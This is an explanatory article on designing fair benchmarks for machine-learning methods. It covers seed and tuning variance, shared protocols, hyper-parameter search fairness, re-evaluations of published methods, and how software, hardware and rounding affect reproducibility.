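# Designing fair shared benchmarks for machine-learning methods: environment, data, metrics, tuning and run-to-run variance

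## What a benchmark of learning methods measures

A machine-learning benchmark is a shared test in which research groups run their methods on the same task, score them by the same measure and rank the results. *The Design and Analysis of Benchmark Experiments* (Hothorn, Leisch and colleagues, 2005) traces the word to land surveying, where it meant a mark on a rock or a wall that served as a reference point for heights. Machine learning took up the practice in the late 1980s, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), an American research agency, wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. Modern benchmarks grew out of DARPA's approach, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes as a shift from grand promises to concrete prediction problems, with public data for building models and unseen data for scoring them.

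A ranking of this kind can compare either finished models or the methods that produce them. The two comparisons need different experiments because of what happens during training.

### One training run

Suppose the task is to read handwritten digits from a collection of small images, each labeled from zero to nine. The researcher first divides the images into three parts, a division called the split. The program learns from the training part. The researcher uses the validation part (called the "development" part in some fields) to choose between versions of the model. The test part is kept aside until the end, when it is used to measure how well the chosen version does on images that played no role in making it. *Dataset splitting*, a page from a University of Cambridge course handbook, explains that data is held back because a lookup table would be enough if the system only ever had to handle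 its training examples.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins by setting the weights to random values. The program then takes a small batch of training images, compares the network's answers with the labels, computes which direction each weight should move to reduce the error, and moves every weight a little that way. It repeats this for thousands of batches, occasionally scoring the network on the validation images and saving the best version so far. When training ends, the saved version classifies the test images, and the share it gets right is the test score, say 84.0%.

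Before training, the researcher chooses settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), the number of images in a batch and the number of layers in the network. These settings are called hyper-parameters, and a complete set of values for them is a configuration. Nobody knows the best configuration in advance, so researchers tune the hyper-parameters by training with several configurations and keeping the one with the best validation score.

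A random-number generator also sets the initial weights and the order of the images, and the seed is the number that starts it. Running the same program with the same seed, software and hardware repeats the run, apart from small numerical differences. A different seed leads to different weights and usually to a slightly different test score.

A learning method is the whole procedure that turns training data into a model, including its hyper-parameter search. A trained model is the predictor that one run of the method produces, or the policy in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting. One method can produce any number of trained models.

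### Which model, or which method?

Suppose a table gives 85.0% for method A and 84.0% for method B, each from one run. A reader may take the table to show that A's trained model is better than B's, or that A is the better method. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrated the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells builds one classifier into it and wants the most accurate one it can find. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter ships the learning algorithm itself, which will train again on each user's mail. Knowing that one trained filter did well on one mailbox is of little use to the second company.

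Researchers who propose methods are mostly in the same position as the e-mail company. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) points out that a researcher who shows a new algorithm beating an old one on some dataset is implicitly claiming that it would also win on other datasets. The trained models in the demonstration are only evidence for that claim.

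Comparing two trained models is fairly easy. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a model's average error on the test set can stand in for its error on new data if the test examples had no influence on the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough. A standard significance test then shows whether the difference in error between two models is larger than chance in the choice of test examples would explain.

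A larger test set makes the scores of these two trained models more exact, but it can't settle which method is better. A might not win again with other training data or another seed, and the only general way to find out is to train again. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) compared a method with itself to show how badly a single comparison can mislead. For each of seven language tasks, such as finding the names of people and places in a text, they trained the same network 100,000 times with different seeds. They labeled half the models as one method and half as another, then tested pairs of models for a significant difference at the 5% level. Because the methods were identical, at most about 5% of pairs should have come out as different, but between 11% and 34% did, depending on the task.

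The significance test was working properly, because those trained models really did differ in quality. The mistake would be to conclude that one method is better because one trained model is better. Training many times and submitting only the best model does not help much either. When Reimers and Gurevych picked the best of 50 runs on each side by validation score, 9% to 29% of the comparisons were still significant.

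### The expected score of a method

If one run is a single draw from many possible runs, the natural thing to compare is the average over all of them. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, defined the error of an algorithm in this way, as an expectation over training sets as well as test examples. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, extended the average to the random choices made during tuning. In the notation used here, a benchmark of methods estimates

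$$\mu_n(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D,\,\xi_H,\,\xi_O,\,T}\Big[\,s\big(A(D;\,\xi_H,\,\xi_O),\;T\big)\Big]$$

*A* is the learning method. *D* is a random draw of *n* examples for training and validation together, and *T* is a separate random draw of test examples from the same source. ξ_H represents the random choices in tuning, such as which configurations the search tries, and ξ_O represents those in training, such as initial weights and data order. *A(D; ξ_H, ξ_O)* is the trained model produced by one complete run of the method, including tuning. The function *s* gives that model's score on the test set, and the expectation 𝔼 is the average over everything listed beneath it. The subscript *n* shows that the result applies to one dataset size, because a method that outperforms another with a thousand examples may do worse than it with a million.

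A single-run table shows one value of the quantity inside the brackets. Averaging over several runs gets closer to μ, provided the runs vary everything the formula averages over. Many benchmarks keep one official split and change only the seed, so their averages estimate only the expected score given those particular training and test examples.

Luo and Barber prove that no procedure that only runs a method and examines the results can reliably establish the method's expected error without further assumptions, unless the available data amount to many times the training-set size *n*. Benchmarks rarely have that much data, so the conclusions drawn from them rest partly on assumptions about the data and the methods.

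Comparing methods by their average score is also a choice. Hothorn and colleagues note that one could instead compare medians or the spread of the scores, and the choice can change the winner. Moreau, in *Reproducibility in AI benchmarking*, describes a comparison of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa scored better on 70 to 80% of single splits, but BERT had the better average because a few RoBERTa runs failed badly. A user who can train several times and discard the failed runs might reasonably prefer RoBERTa.

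*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) raises a related objection. If the aim is to compare the best models that two architectures can yield, the seed is one more hyper-parameter to optimise, and averaging over seeds only brings in inferior models. The aim does determine what to measure, but picking a good seed helps only if its advantage carries over to new data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) gives reason to doubt that it does. Networks in that study averaged 94.42% accuracy, and some seeds exceeded 95%. To test whether those seeds were better, the study scored each network on two separate sets of data, with 60,000 networks for each length of training. After long training, a high score on one set barely predicted the score on the other, which suggests that the top seeds' advantage was mostly specific to the test set.

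The formula also treats tuning as part of the method. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) explain in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* that it belongs there because most training algorithms are templates, which nobody can run without first setting the hyper-parameters. They tuned AdamW, a widely used rule for updating weights, within two plausible ranges of settings, one entirely inside the other. With 20 trials each, the typical best validation error of an image classifier was 23.3% for the narrow range and 24.3% for the broad one. Researchers who tuned their own method within the narrow range and a rival within the broad one could therefore report an improvement of one percentage point even if both methods were AdamW.

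Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, add that the search must use only data from *D*. Looking at the test examples during the search spoils the measurement. Within that limit, a method that is easy to tune gets a better expected score, which is appropriate because its users will have to tune it too.

### The protocol

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a predictive benchmark as a learning problem, a dataset with a standard split, a metric and a public leaderboard. That is enough for ranking trained models. A comparison of methods also has to govern how the models come about, and the full set of rules for doing so is the protocol. It has five parts:

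- Environment: the code, library versions, hardware, simulator versions and resource limits under which training and scoring happen.
- Data: the datasets, their preparation and their splits, with rules on what each part of a split may serve for.
- Metrics: the measures that turn a model's output into a score, and the rule for combining scores across tasks.
- Tuning: which configurations each method may try, how many of them, and on what grounds it picks one.
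- Repetition: how many times each method trains, and which random choices change from one run to the next.

Moreau observes that without a common protocol, every paper rebuilds its own data preparation, metrics and baselines (the older methods used for comparison), so results from different papers are not comparable. Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf, a benchmark that gives training algorithms a common protocol. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which every submission trains the same nine combinations of model and dataset on the same four graphics processors, and the score depends on the time it needs to reach a set quality. In one of the two tracks, a submission must use a single configuration throughout, and any time it spends trying out settings counts against it. The second-placed entry in that track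 was named after a newer optimiser, AdEMAMix, but its settings made it in effect a well-tuned AdamW, so the name on a leaderboard does not reliably identify the method behind it.

### Three causes of a one-point lead

Each row below uses invented figures to give a different possible explanation for the earlier table, in which A scored 85.0% and B scored 84.0%. The last two columns show what each method would have averaged over 20 runs under the same protocol.

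| Cause of the lead | A, single run | B, single run | A, mean of 20 runs | B, mean of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better method | 85.0 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| Different protocol | 85.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| Chance | 85.0 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.6 |

If A is the better method, it keeps its lead. In the "different protocol" row, A's inventors tried 50 configurations of their own method but copied B's score from an older paper in which B got only five. B catches up once it also gets 50 configurations. The experiment with the two ranges for AdamW is a real case with an effect of the same size.

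In the "chance" row the methods are equally good, but A had a lucky run and B an unlucky one. If the scores of single runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point, two equal methods will score a point or more apart about one time in six. This also happens in practice. The study of lucky seeds found pairs of seeds whose networks differed by more than a point, even after long training.

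The two single-run columns can't distinguish these explanations, and in practice a lead can have all three causes at once. Repeating the runs only reduces the effect of chance. If the inventors of A had trained B 20 times with the old search over five configurations, B's average would have stayed near 84.0, and the gap in tuning would have looked like a difference between the methods.

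## What makes a comparison fair

The case for a shared protocol starts by splitting an observed gap into parts. Suppose the inventors of method A score it under their own protocol, P, and copy B's score from a paper whose authors used another protocol, Q. Write μ_P(A) for A's expected score under P, and ε for the amount by which a measured score misses its expected value. Then

$$s_A-s_B=\underbrace{\mu_P(A)-\mu_P(B)}_{\text{method effect}}+\underbrace{\mu_P(B)-\mu_Q(B)}_{\text{protocol effect}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B}_{\text{noise}}$$

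In the earlier invented example, where B's old score came from a search over only five configurations, the one-point lead consisted of a method effect of 0.1 and a protocol effect of 0.9. If both methods train under P, the protocol effect is zero. A researcher can then repeat the runs to measure the noise and tell whether a method effect remains.

### Do the premises hold?

The sum holds because the two μ_P(B) terms cancel. Sharing a protocol removes the difference between protocols, but the method effect still depends on which protocol the methods share. A's advantage under P may shrink or change sign under another protocol.

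The protocol effect can easily be the largest of the three. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) cites an experiment on programs that search for good network designs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a better training procedure (longer training, wider networks, stronger random alterations of the images) added 3 percentage points of accuracy, while choosing the best design added less than one.

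There is reason to doubt that published scores can be corrected for differences in protocol, though doing so would take less work than re-running every method. *SURE-EVAL* (2026) re-ran three speech-synthesis systems under one procedure and compared the error rates with the published ones. On Chinese, the new rates ranged from 0.02 points lower to 0.10 points higher, while on English all three were lower, by 0.23 to 0.52 points. These were finished models, but if the shift varies by system and language, there is no fixed correction to apply.

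Training one tuned configuration with several seeds can understate the noise, because it leaves out the variation from tuning. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), a benchmark of optimisers (the rules that update a network's weights), tuned each optimiser once and then trained the chosen configuration with ten seeds. When it repeated the tuning for two optimisers with new seeds, the search could choose a different configuration, and the whole set of ten scores shifted, sometimes by enough to change the ranking.

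A comparison based on very few repeated runs may be inconclusive. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) reports small-gain experiments in which single runs showed improvements of 0.46 to 2.29 points. With three seeds, some of these gains were significant under a standard t-test, but none were under a more cautious test on paired runs. The cautious test could hardly have shown significance, because three differences have only eight possible patterns of plus and minus signs, so a two-sided test that flips the signs can't give a p-value much below 0.25.

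### Identical settings or an equal chance

A shared protocol can give every method the same settings or the same opportunity to find good ones. These differ because the same setting can have different effects in different methods, as the learning rate does in optimisers. Plain gradient descent moves a weight by the learning rate times the gradient (the slope of the error with respect to that weight). Adam, on which AdamW is based, first divides the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a steady gradient moves the weight by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient is.

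If a benchmark sets the learning rate to 0.1 for both gradient descent and Adam, and the gradient is steady at 0.01, each step of gradient descent moves the weight by 0.001, while each step of Adam moves it by about 0.1, a hundred times as far. Multiplying the error function by ten would make gradient descent's steps ten times longer and leave Adam's unchanged. Because the same learning rate has a different effect in each method, the winner may simply be the method that the chosen value happens to suit.

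Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that giving two optimisers the same search space, such as the same range of learning rates, isn't neutral either, because hyper-parameters with the same name can have different units. The best values can differ even between closely related optimisers. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that the best weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

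Choi and colleagues also showed that the choice of search space can change the result of a comparison. Some optimisers contain others as special cases. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, becomes plain gradient descent when that part is zero, and Adam can imitate momentum if ε, a normally small constant in its denominator, is made very large. With unlimited tuning, the more general optimiser can't do worse than its special case. Earlier comparisons had left ε at its default and found that Adam did worse than momentum. When Choi and colleagues tuned every hyper-parameter, with tens to hundreds of trials per task, Adam never did worse than momentum.

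Imposing identical settings on two methods compares two configurations and provides little evidence about the methods. But giving methods "an equal chance" can mean several things, and each meaning favours different methods.

| Meaning of fairness | What is equal | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings | The value of each shared hyper-parameter | The method for which someone chose those values |
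| Same number of trials | The number of configurations each method may try | Methods with few hyper-parameters or a well-placed search space, and slow methods, whose trials cost no more than fast ones |
| Same compute | Total processor time for search and training | Methods that train quickly and can try more configurations |
| Each method at its best | Nothing; the search runs until it stops finding improvements | Flexible methods with many hyper-parameters |

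Giving every method the same number of tuning trials can strongly favor methods with fewer hyper-parameters. Suppose that a random value of any hyper-parameter has an even chance of being good, and that a method works only if all its values are good. In 20 random trials, a method with two hyper-parameters has a 99.7% chance of finding a working configuration, while a method with six has a chance of about 27%. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) accepted this advantage as fair because users have to tune too.

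Counting the compute each method uses can greatly change a comparison. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, timed several recommenders on one machine with a popular set of film ratings. NeuMF, a neural method, took four hours to train and a simple linear method took about 12 seconds, so one NeuMF run takes as long as about 1,200 runs of the linear method. AlgoPerf counts search time against a submission in one of its tracks.

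*How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) criticises two ways of comparing methods. Comparing them at their best settings hides the effort of finding those settings, which varies greatly between optimisers. Comparing them under random search exaggerates that effort and makes performance look worse than it would be in practice. Lindauer and Hutter avoid choosing a single compute budget by plotting each method's score against the compute it has used. Readers with small and large budgets can then choose different methods based on the same experiment.

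### Re-running published methods

Between 2017 and 2020, several groups re-ran published methods with similar aims. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs of recurrent network, which read text one word at a time. These were the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997, and two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, the latter found by an automated search. Melis and colleagues gave all three the same number of weights and ran the same automatic tuner on each until tuning seemed to have converged, which took thousands of trials.

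Melis and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, published models of about this size had reached 69.0 for the LSTM, 65.4 for the highway network and 64.0 for NAS. After tuning, the LSTM came first with 58.3, ahead of NAS with 59.7 and the highway network with 62.2. Retraining with new seeds changed the scores by about 0.4, and they treated a gap of 1.0 as reliable.

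Lucic and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. They trained seven variants on four datasets with essentially one architecture, tried 100 random configurations of each variant on each dataset, and retrained the best configuration 50 times. They scored each variant by a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. The variant that did best on photographs of faces (30.0, against 38.9 for the runner-up) did worst on handwritten digits (20.3, against 6.7 for the best). Most variants reached similar scores given enough search, and a weaker variant with a large budget could beat a better one with a small budget. They selected models by their distance to test images, so all the scores may be slightly too good, even though every variant followed the same protocol.

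In recommender systems, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences. Seven could be reproduced, and simple methods often beat six of those. A follow-up covered 26 papers, of which 12 were reproducible, and simpler methods could outperform 11 of the 12. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues kept each paper's own datasets and metrics, so the protocol was common within each comparison but not across papers. They searched 50 configurations for every simple baseline and, with one exception, left the neural methods at their published settings, because the inventors had already tuned those for the same data. They also found that some of the original papers had tuned their baselines less than the new method. In one, the researchers had fixed the embedding size (how many numbers represent each user or item) at 64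 for all the baselines, although different models need different sizes.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers in the field often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested 14 methods with the same network and image processing. For each method, they searched 50 configurations by cross-validation, in which different parts of the training data serve in turn as validation data, and trained the best configuration ten times. On bird photographs, the contrastive loss had the highest share of correct nearest matches, 68.1%. It trailed the best method by about four points on cars and three on retail products. There had been some progress, but far less than the papers claimed. Many of them had copied weak baseline scores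 from an earlier paper instead of running the old methods properly.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a testbed for methods that train on several kinds of data, or domains, and must then work on an unseen one, such as cartoons after photographs. They used it to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets. The baseline was empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average training error over all the training domains together. Each algorithm got a random search of 20 trials for every test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new configurations, initial weights and splits, so that the effect of a lucky search would appear as variation between the repeats. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

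Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also varied the rule for picking a configuration, because nobody has validation data from a domain that is supposed to be unseen. One rule used validation data from the training domains. Another held out each training domain in turn. The third used data from the test domain. They do not consider this a valid benchmark, and they let each algorithm consult that data only 20 times. The table gives accuracy in percent. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) is one of the rival algorithms, and Colored MNIST is a set of digits whose color is a misleading clue.

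| Data used to pick the configuration | ERM, all datasets | Best rival, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No rival beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule for choosing hyper-parameters. But on Colored MNIST, ERM and IRM tied under one rule and were almost 12 points apart under another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete without such a rule. Their ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, but they warn that this doesn't refute the earlier work, since they used a larger network and stronger image alterations.

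For *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 critical surveys and found poorly tuned baselines and unreported implementation details in many fields, from information retrieval to reinforcement learning.

Wen and colleagues recently compared AdamW with ten other optimisers for training language models. Papers had claimed that new optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but many of those papers used a standard recipe in which tuning the learning rate alone could make AdamW up to twice as fast. Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser by adjusting one hyper-parameter at a time until nothing improved. After this tuning, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Optimisers that treat the weights as matrices did have a real advantage, at about 1.3 times AdamW's speed on models with up to about half a billion weights. For the largest models, with 1.2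 billion weights, the advantage was about 1.1 times, though they extrapolated the settings for that size from smaller models.

### How researchers tune and repeat

A survey of authors at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020 shows common practice when most of these re-runs appeared. About 36% of the NeurIPS authors and 49% of the ICLR authors replied. The vast majority of those who ran experiments tuned their hyper-parameters, almost half of them by hand and most of the others by grid search. They typically tuned three to five hyper-parameters with fewer than 50 training runs. Most also tuned their baselines, but the answers do not show whether the baselines got equal effort. A typical paper reported four results per model and task, and about half the authors changed the seed between experiments.

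*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews the research that grew out of SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported that their own was the best overall. The exception was also the only study with a preregistered protocol. A reported win is therefore very weak evidence that a method is better, and a method that led in one study ranked below the new proposal in every later study that included it. The review also scored studies on seven low-effort points of good practice. The median study met three, and the median rose only from three before 2010 to four since 2021.

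### Methods that suit the protocol

If researchers choose protocols that suit their own methods, a shared protocol might only shift the favouritism to whoever designs the benchmark. In a mild case, Musgrave and colleagues found that FastAP did poorly when they trained with batches of 32 images. With batches of 256 on the bird photographs, FastAP caught up with the other methods, whose results hardly changed. Melis and colleagues conceded that their setup might favour LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned that network well.

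The problem is more serious when two careful benchmarks disagree. Wen and colleagues found that an optimiser called Muon beat one called Mars, while Semenov and colleagues found the reverse in the same year. Wen's group attributes this mainly to batch size. Semenov's group did its most thorough tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), which suit a few graphics processors, while Wen's group used batches of at least 400,000, which suit a large cluster. Mars averages out noise in the gradients, so it should help more with small batches, which are noisier. If this explanation is right, both rankings may be correct, each for its own kind of hardware.

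Benchmark designers have responded in several ways. Choi and colleagues give each optimiser its own search space, then check that the best values are not at its edge, which would mean that a wider search might find better ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow each algorithm to have its own rule for model selection. Wen and colleagues vary the protocol, using four model sizes and several amounts of training data, and report where the ranking changes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ask for "rules of the game" that are realistic as well as precise for the choices that everyone must share. An advantage under a protocol is useful in practice if the protocol resembles the conditions in which people will use the methods.

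These replies weaken the objection but do not remove it, because somebody still has to choose the search spaces. Choi and colleagues say that prior experience guided their first guesses and that they can't easily quantify the effort involved. Researchers have the most experience with established methods, so when they run the same search on a new method, they know less about where its good settings lie. Lucic and colleagues noted that the research community had already tuned several popular GANs, which could make a comparison at recommended settings unfair to the rest.

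## Fixing the software, hardware and simulators

Changing only the underlying code, libraries or machine can change a method's score, so a protocol has to fix every layer of the environment.

### The layers of an environment

The top layer to fix is the code of the method itself. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with many public implementations. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained five of them on 56 Atari games with the same hyper-parameters. Three implementations beat a professional human player in half of their runs, while the other two did so in fewer than 15%. They also repeated three experiments from a much-cited study of another algorithm's hyper-parameters, using a different implementation, and only one of the three conclusions held.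 In the other two experiments, the setting that had originally performed best no longer beat all the others, though with five runs per setting a modest advantage could easily have gone undetected.

Many groups share the same training code, so a single bug can distort a line of research. Language models often learn to reason through supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. Several papers reported better results from methods that mix the two stages. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that the baselines in many of these papers came from faulty code. To save GPU memory, the DeepSpeed library can process a batch in pieces and run the optimiser on the CPU, but a bug passed on only the gradients from the first piece. A second bug, in the OpenRLHF framework, weighted the loss incorrectly.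 Fixing both raised the average score of fine-tuning alone from 48.3 to 54.0.

The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, which the mixed methods' framework doesn't use, so it weakened only the baselines they were compared with. With correct code, the two-stage baseline averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, against 53.2 for the best mixed method. One mixed method stayed ahead on tests outside mathematics.

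Frameworks use default values for any settings the researcher doesn't specify. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists three defaults that differ silently between the reinforcement-learning frameworks TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, which are used to train language models. One determines how the loss is averaged over answers of different lengths. According to *Rollout Cards*, correcting that rule alone raised the score on a mathematics competition by 7.3 points, although the comparison was with a separately trained model.

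Library versions and faults can also affect results. *Rollout Cards* cites a case in which the same seed gave different reward curves under versions 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 of vLLM, a library that generates text during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a fault in which the training code stopped sending updated weights to vLLM after a pause. The run continued without a warning, but the reward never improved. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that older versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on graphics processors (GPUs), were more likely to make programs run out of memory. In AlgoPerf, the benchmark they were running, a submission that runs out of memory fails the task.

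The accelerator, the chip that does most of the arithmetic, can determine whether repeated runs give the same result. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier ten times with all the seeds fixed. Every run reached the same accuracy on Google's TPU, but on an NVIDIA V100 GPU the accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 points.

In reinforcement learning, the environment also includes the simulator. One of the three better PPO implementations used the simulator library Gym, and the other two used its successor, Gymnasium, which ends every Atari game after 108,000 frames. Gym's default allowed longer games. In the game Atlantis, the implementation with Gym averaged 2.09 million points, while the other two averaged 0.88 and 0.95 million. When Hundal and colleagues imposed the 108,000-frame limit, its average fell to 0.85 million. The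 three implementations had differed significantly in nine games, and imposing the limit removed the difference in three of them. The implementations also clipped and averaged gradients differently, but this did not explain the gaps.

Time and memory limits can affect scores even when the task stays the same. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for finished AI agents, scores differed by 6 points across six resource settings, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench now run the tasks with ample resources first, then choose limits that leave the scores unchanged.

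### The same task in JAX and PyTorch

AlgoPerf scores training algorithms by time and accepts submissions in either of two neural-network frameworks, JAX or PyTorch. Its engineers therefore had to build every task twice without favoring either framework. Given the same batch and initial weights, the two versions had to produce the same outputs and gradients, apart from rounding. Both also had to be about as fast as a skilled engineer could make them.

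Using the function with the same name in each framework wasn't enough, because the defaults differ. The GELU activation, a function that many networks apply between layers, multiplies its input *x* by Φ(*x*), the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. PyTorch computes Φ exactly by default, while JAX uses an approximation based on the hyperbolic tangent. At *x* = 1 the results are about 0.8413 and 0.8412. The frameworks also have different defaults for ε, the small constant that layer normalisation adds to avoid dividing by zero when it rescales a layer's values by their standard deviation.

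The initial weights differed more visibly. For an ordinary linear layer, JAX draws them from a bell curve and PyTorch from a uniform distribution. PyTorch had no function for JAX's rule, so the engineers wrote one. They also used the same data pipeline for both versions where they could. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they wrote PyTorch code to match the random image alterations in the JAX version.

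Versions that compute the same thing can still run at different speeds. PyTorch's LSTM layer used a custom kernel, a small program written for the GPU, which made one speech-recognition task run twice as fast as in JAX. The engineers added a similar kernel to JAX. PyTorch was slower on most other tasks, and a large part of the fix was moving to PyTorch 2.0, which can compile a whole model into efficient GPU code instead of sending operations to the GPU one by one. They had to remove code that the compiler couldn't handle, because that code split the model into separate parts. Compiling the loss function as well as the model made several tasks much faster, though most tutorials implied that only the model needed compiling.

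The table shows projected training times, in minutes, for the same AdamW baseline on four of the eight tasks before and after these changes. Kasimbeg and colleagues timed the first fifth of training on eight V100 GPUs and extrapolated to the rest.

| Task | JAX before | PyTorch before | JAX after | PyTorch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | 127 | 213 | 136 | 122 |
| Properties of molecules | 306 | 398 | 399 | 445 |
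| Translation | 804 | 972 | 782 | 792 |
| Medical image reconstruction | 148 | 163 | 145 | 163 |

Kasimbeg and colleagues say the original gaps reached 60%, though their timings for click prediction give 68%. After the fixes, the gap was no more than about 12% on any of the eight tasks, and PyTorch was the faster framework on three. The smaller gaps make comparisons fairer, but they don't necessarily mean the code is faster. On the molecule task, both versions became slower while the gap shrank from 30% to 12%. The engineers also upgraded the frameworks and the CUDA drivers between the two timings, so comparing times from before and after the upgrade isn't fair.

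### Why the same seed can give different results

A seed fixes the random numbers but not the rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

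A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. In some operations, each thread adds its share to the total as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition can change from run to run. Frameworks may also test several algorithms for an operation and pick the fastest, which isn't always the same one. The resulting rounding differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step starts from the weights the last step produced. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model.

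Moving to another type of chip can also change the results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that a single GPU usually repeats a matrix multiplication exactly, but different GPU designs may use different kernels for it. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that the random numbers can differ too, because a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each generate a different sequence from the same seed.

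In 2022, Zhuang and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on hardware and software that are now several generations old. They compared networks trained with different seeds to networks that shared a seed and differed only through rounding. For a common image classifier on ImageNet, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.10 percentage points in both groups. But two networks that differed only through rounding disagreed on 14.7% of the test images, compared with 14.9% for two networks with different seeds.

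The same study found much larger effects on subgroups. On a set of celebrity photographs, with both kinds of randomness present, the standard deviation of accuracy for older people was up to 3.3 times that of overall accuracy. For men, the standard deviation of the false negative rate (the share of positive cases that the model misses) was 4.6 times the overall figure. Men with the positive label made up only 0.8% of the data, and a rate based on few examples moves more when a single prediction changes. A benchmark that reports subgroup scores therefore needs more repeated runs than one that reports only overall accuracy.

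Zhuang and colleagues also found that the effects of different noise sources are not additive, so removing one source may leave nearly all the variation. Later measurements on language models show the same pattern. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Independent, additive effects would have given a combined figure of about 0.0105. Each estimate rests on just five models, but *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also found substantial variation in benchmark accuracy among larger models trained on data in the same order.

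Scoring can be more stable than training. *WinDOM* (2026) reports that one trained model got 278 of 510 items right on each of three H100 GPUs. When the model was retrained with three seeds, its accuracy on the same test varied over a range of 0.4 points.

### Three aims of reproducibility

The strictest aim is bit-identical repetition, in which a second run produces exactly the same weights. Most frameworks have a deterministic mode that achieves this on one machine, but it slows training. Zhuang and colleagues found that it added about 1% to the GPU time of one small network, while another network with large filters took about 7.5 times as long on an older GPU. Exact repetition across different hardware is harder. Donaghy and colleagues achieved it for a language model with 1.6 billion weights by fixing the order of every sum and computing each random number directly from the seed and its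 position. Training took about five times as long as in ordinary PyTorch on six machines, and nearly seven times as long on one. This slowdown may be acceptable for an audit, since anyone can then check that a model came from the declared data, but the method would be too slow to use for every run in most benchmarks.

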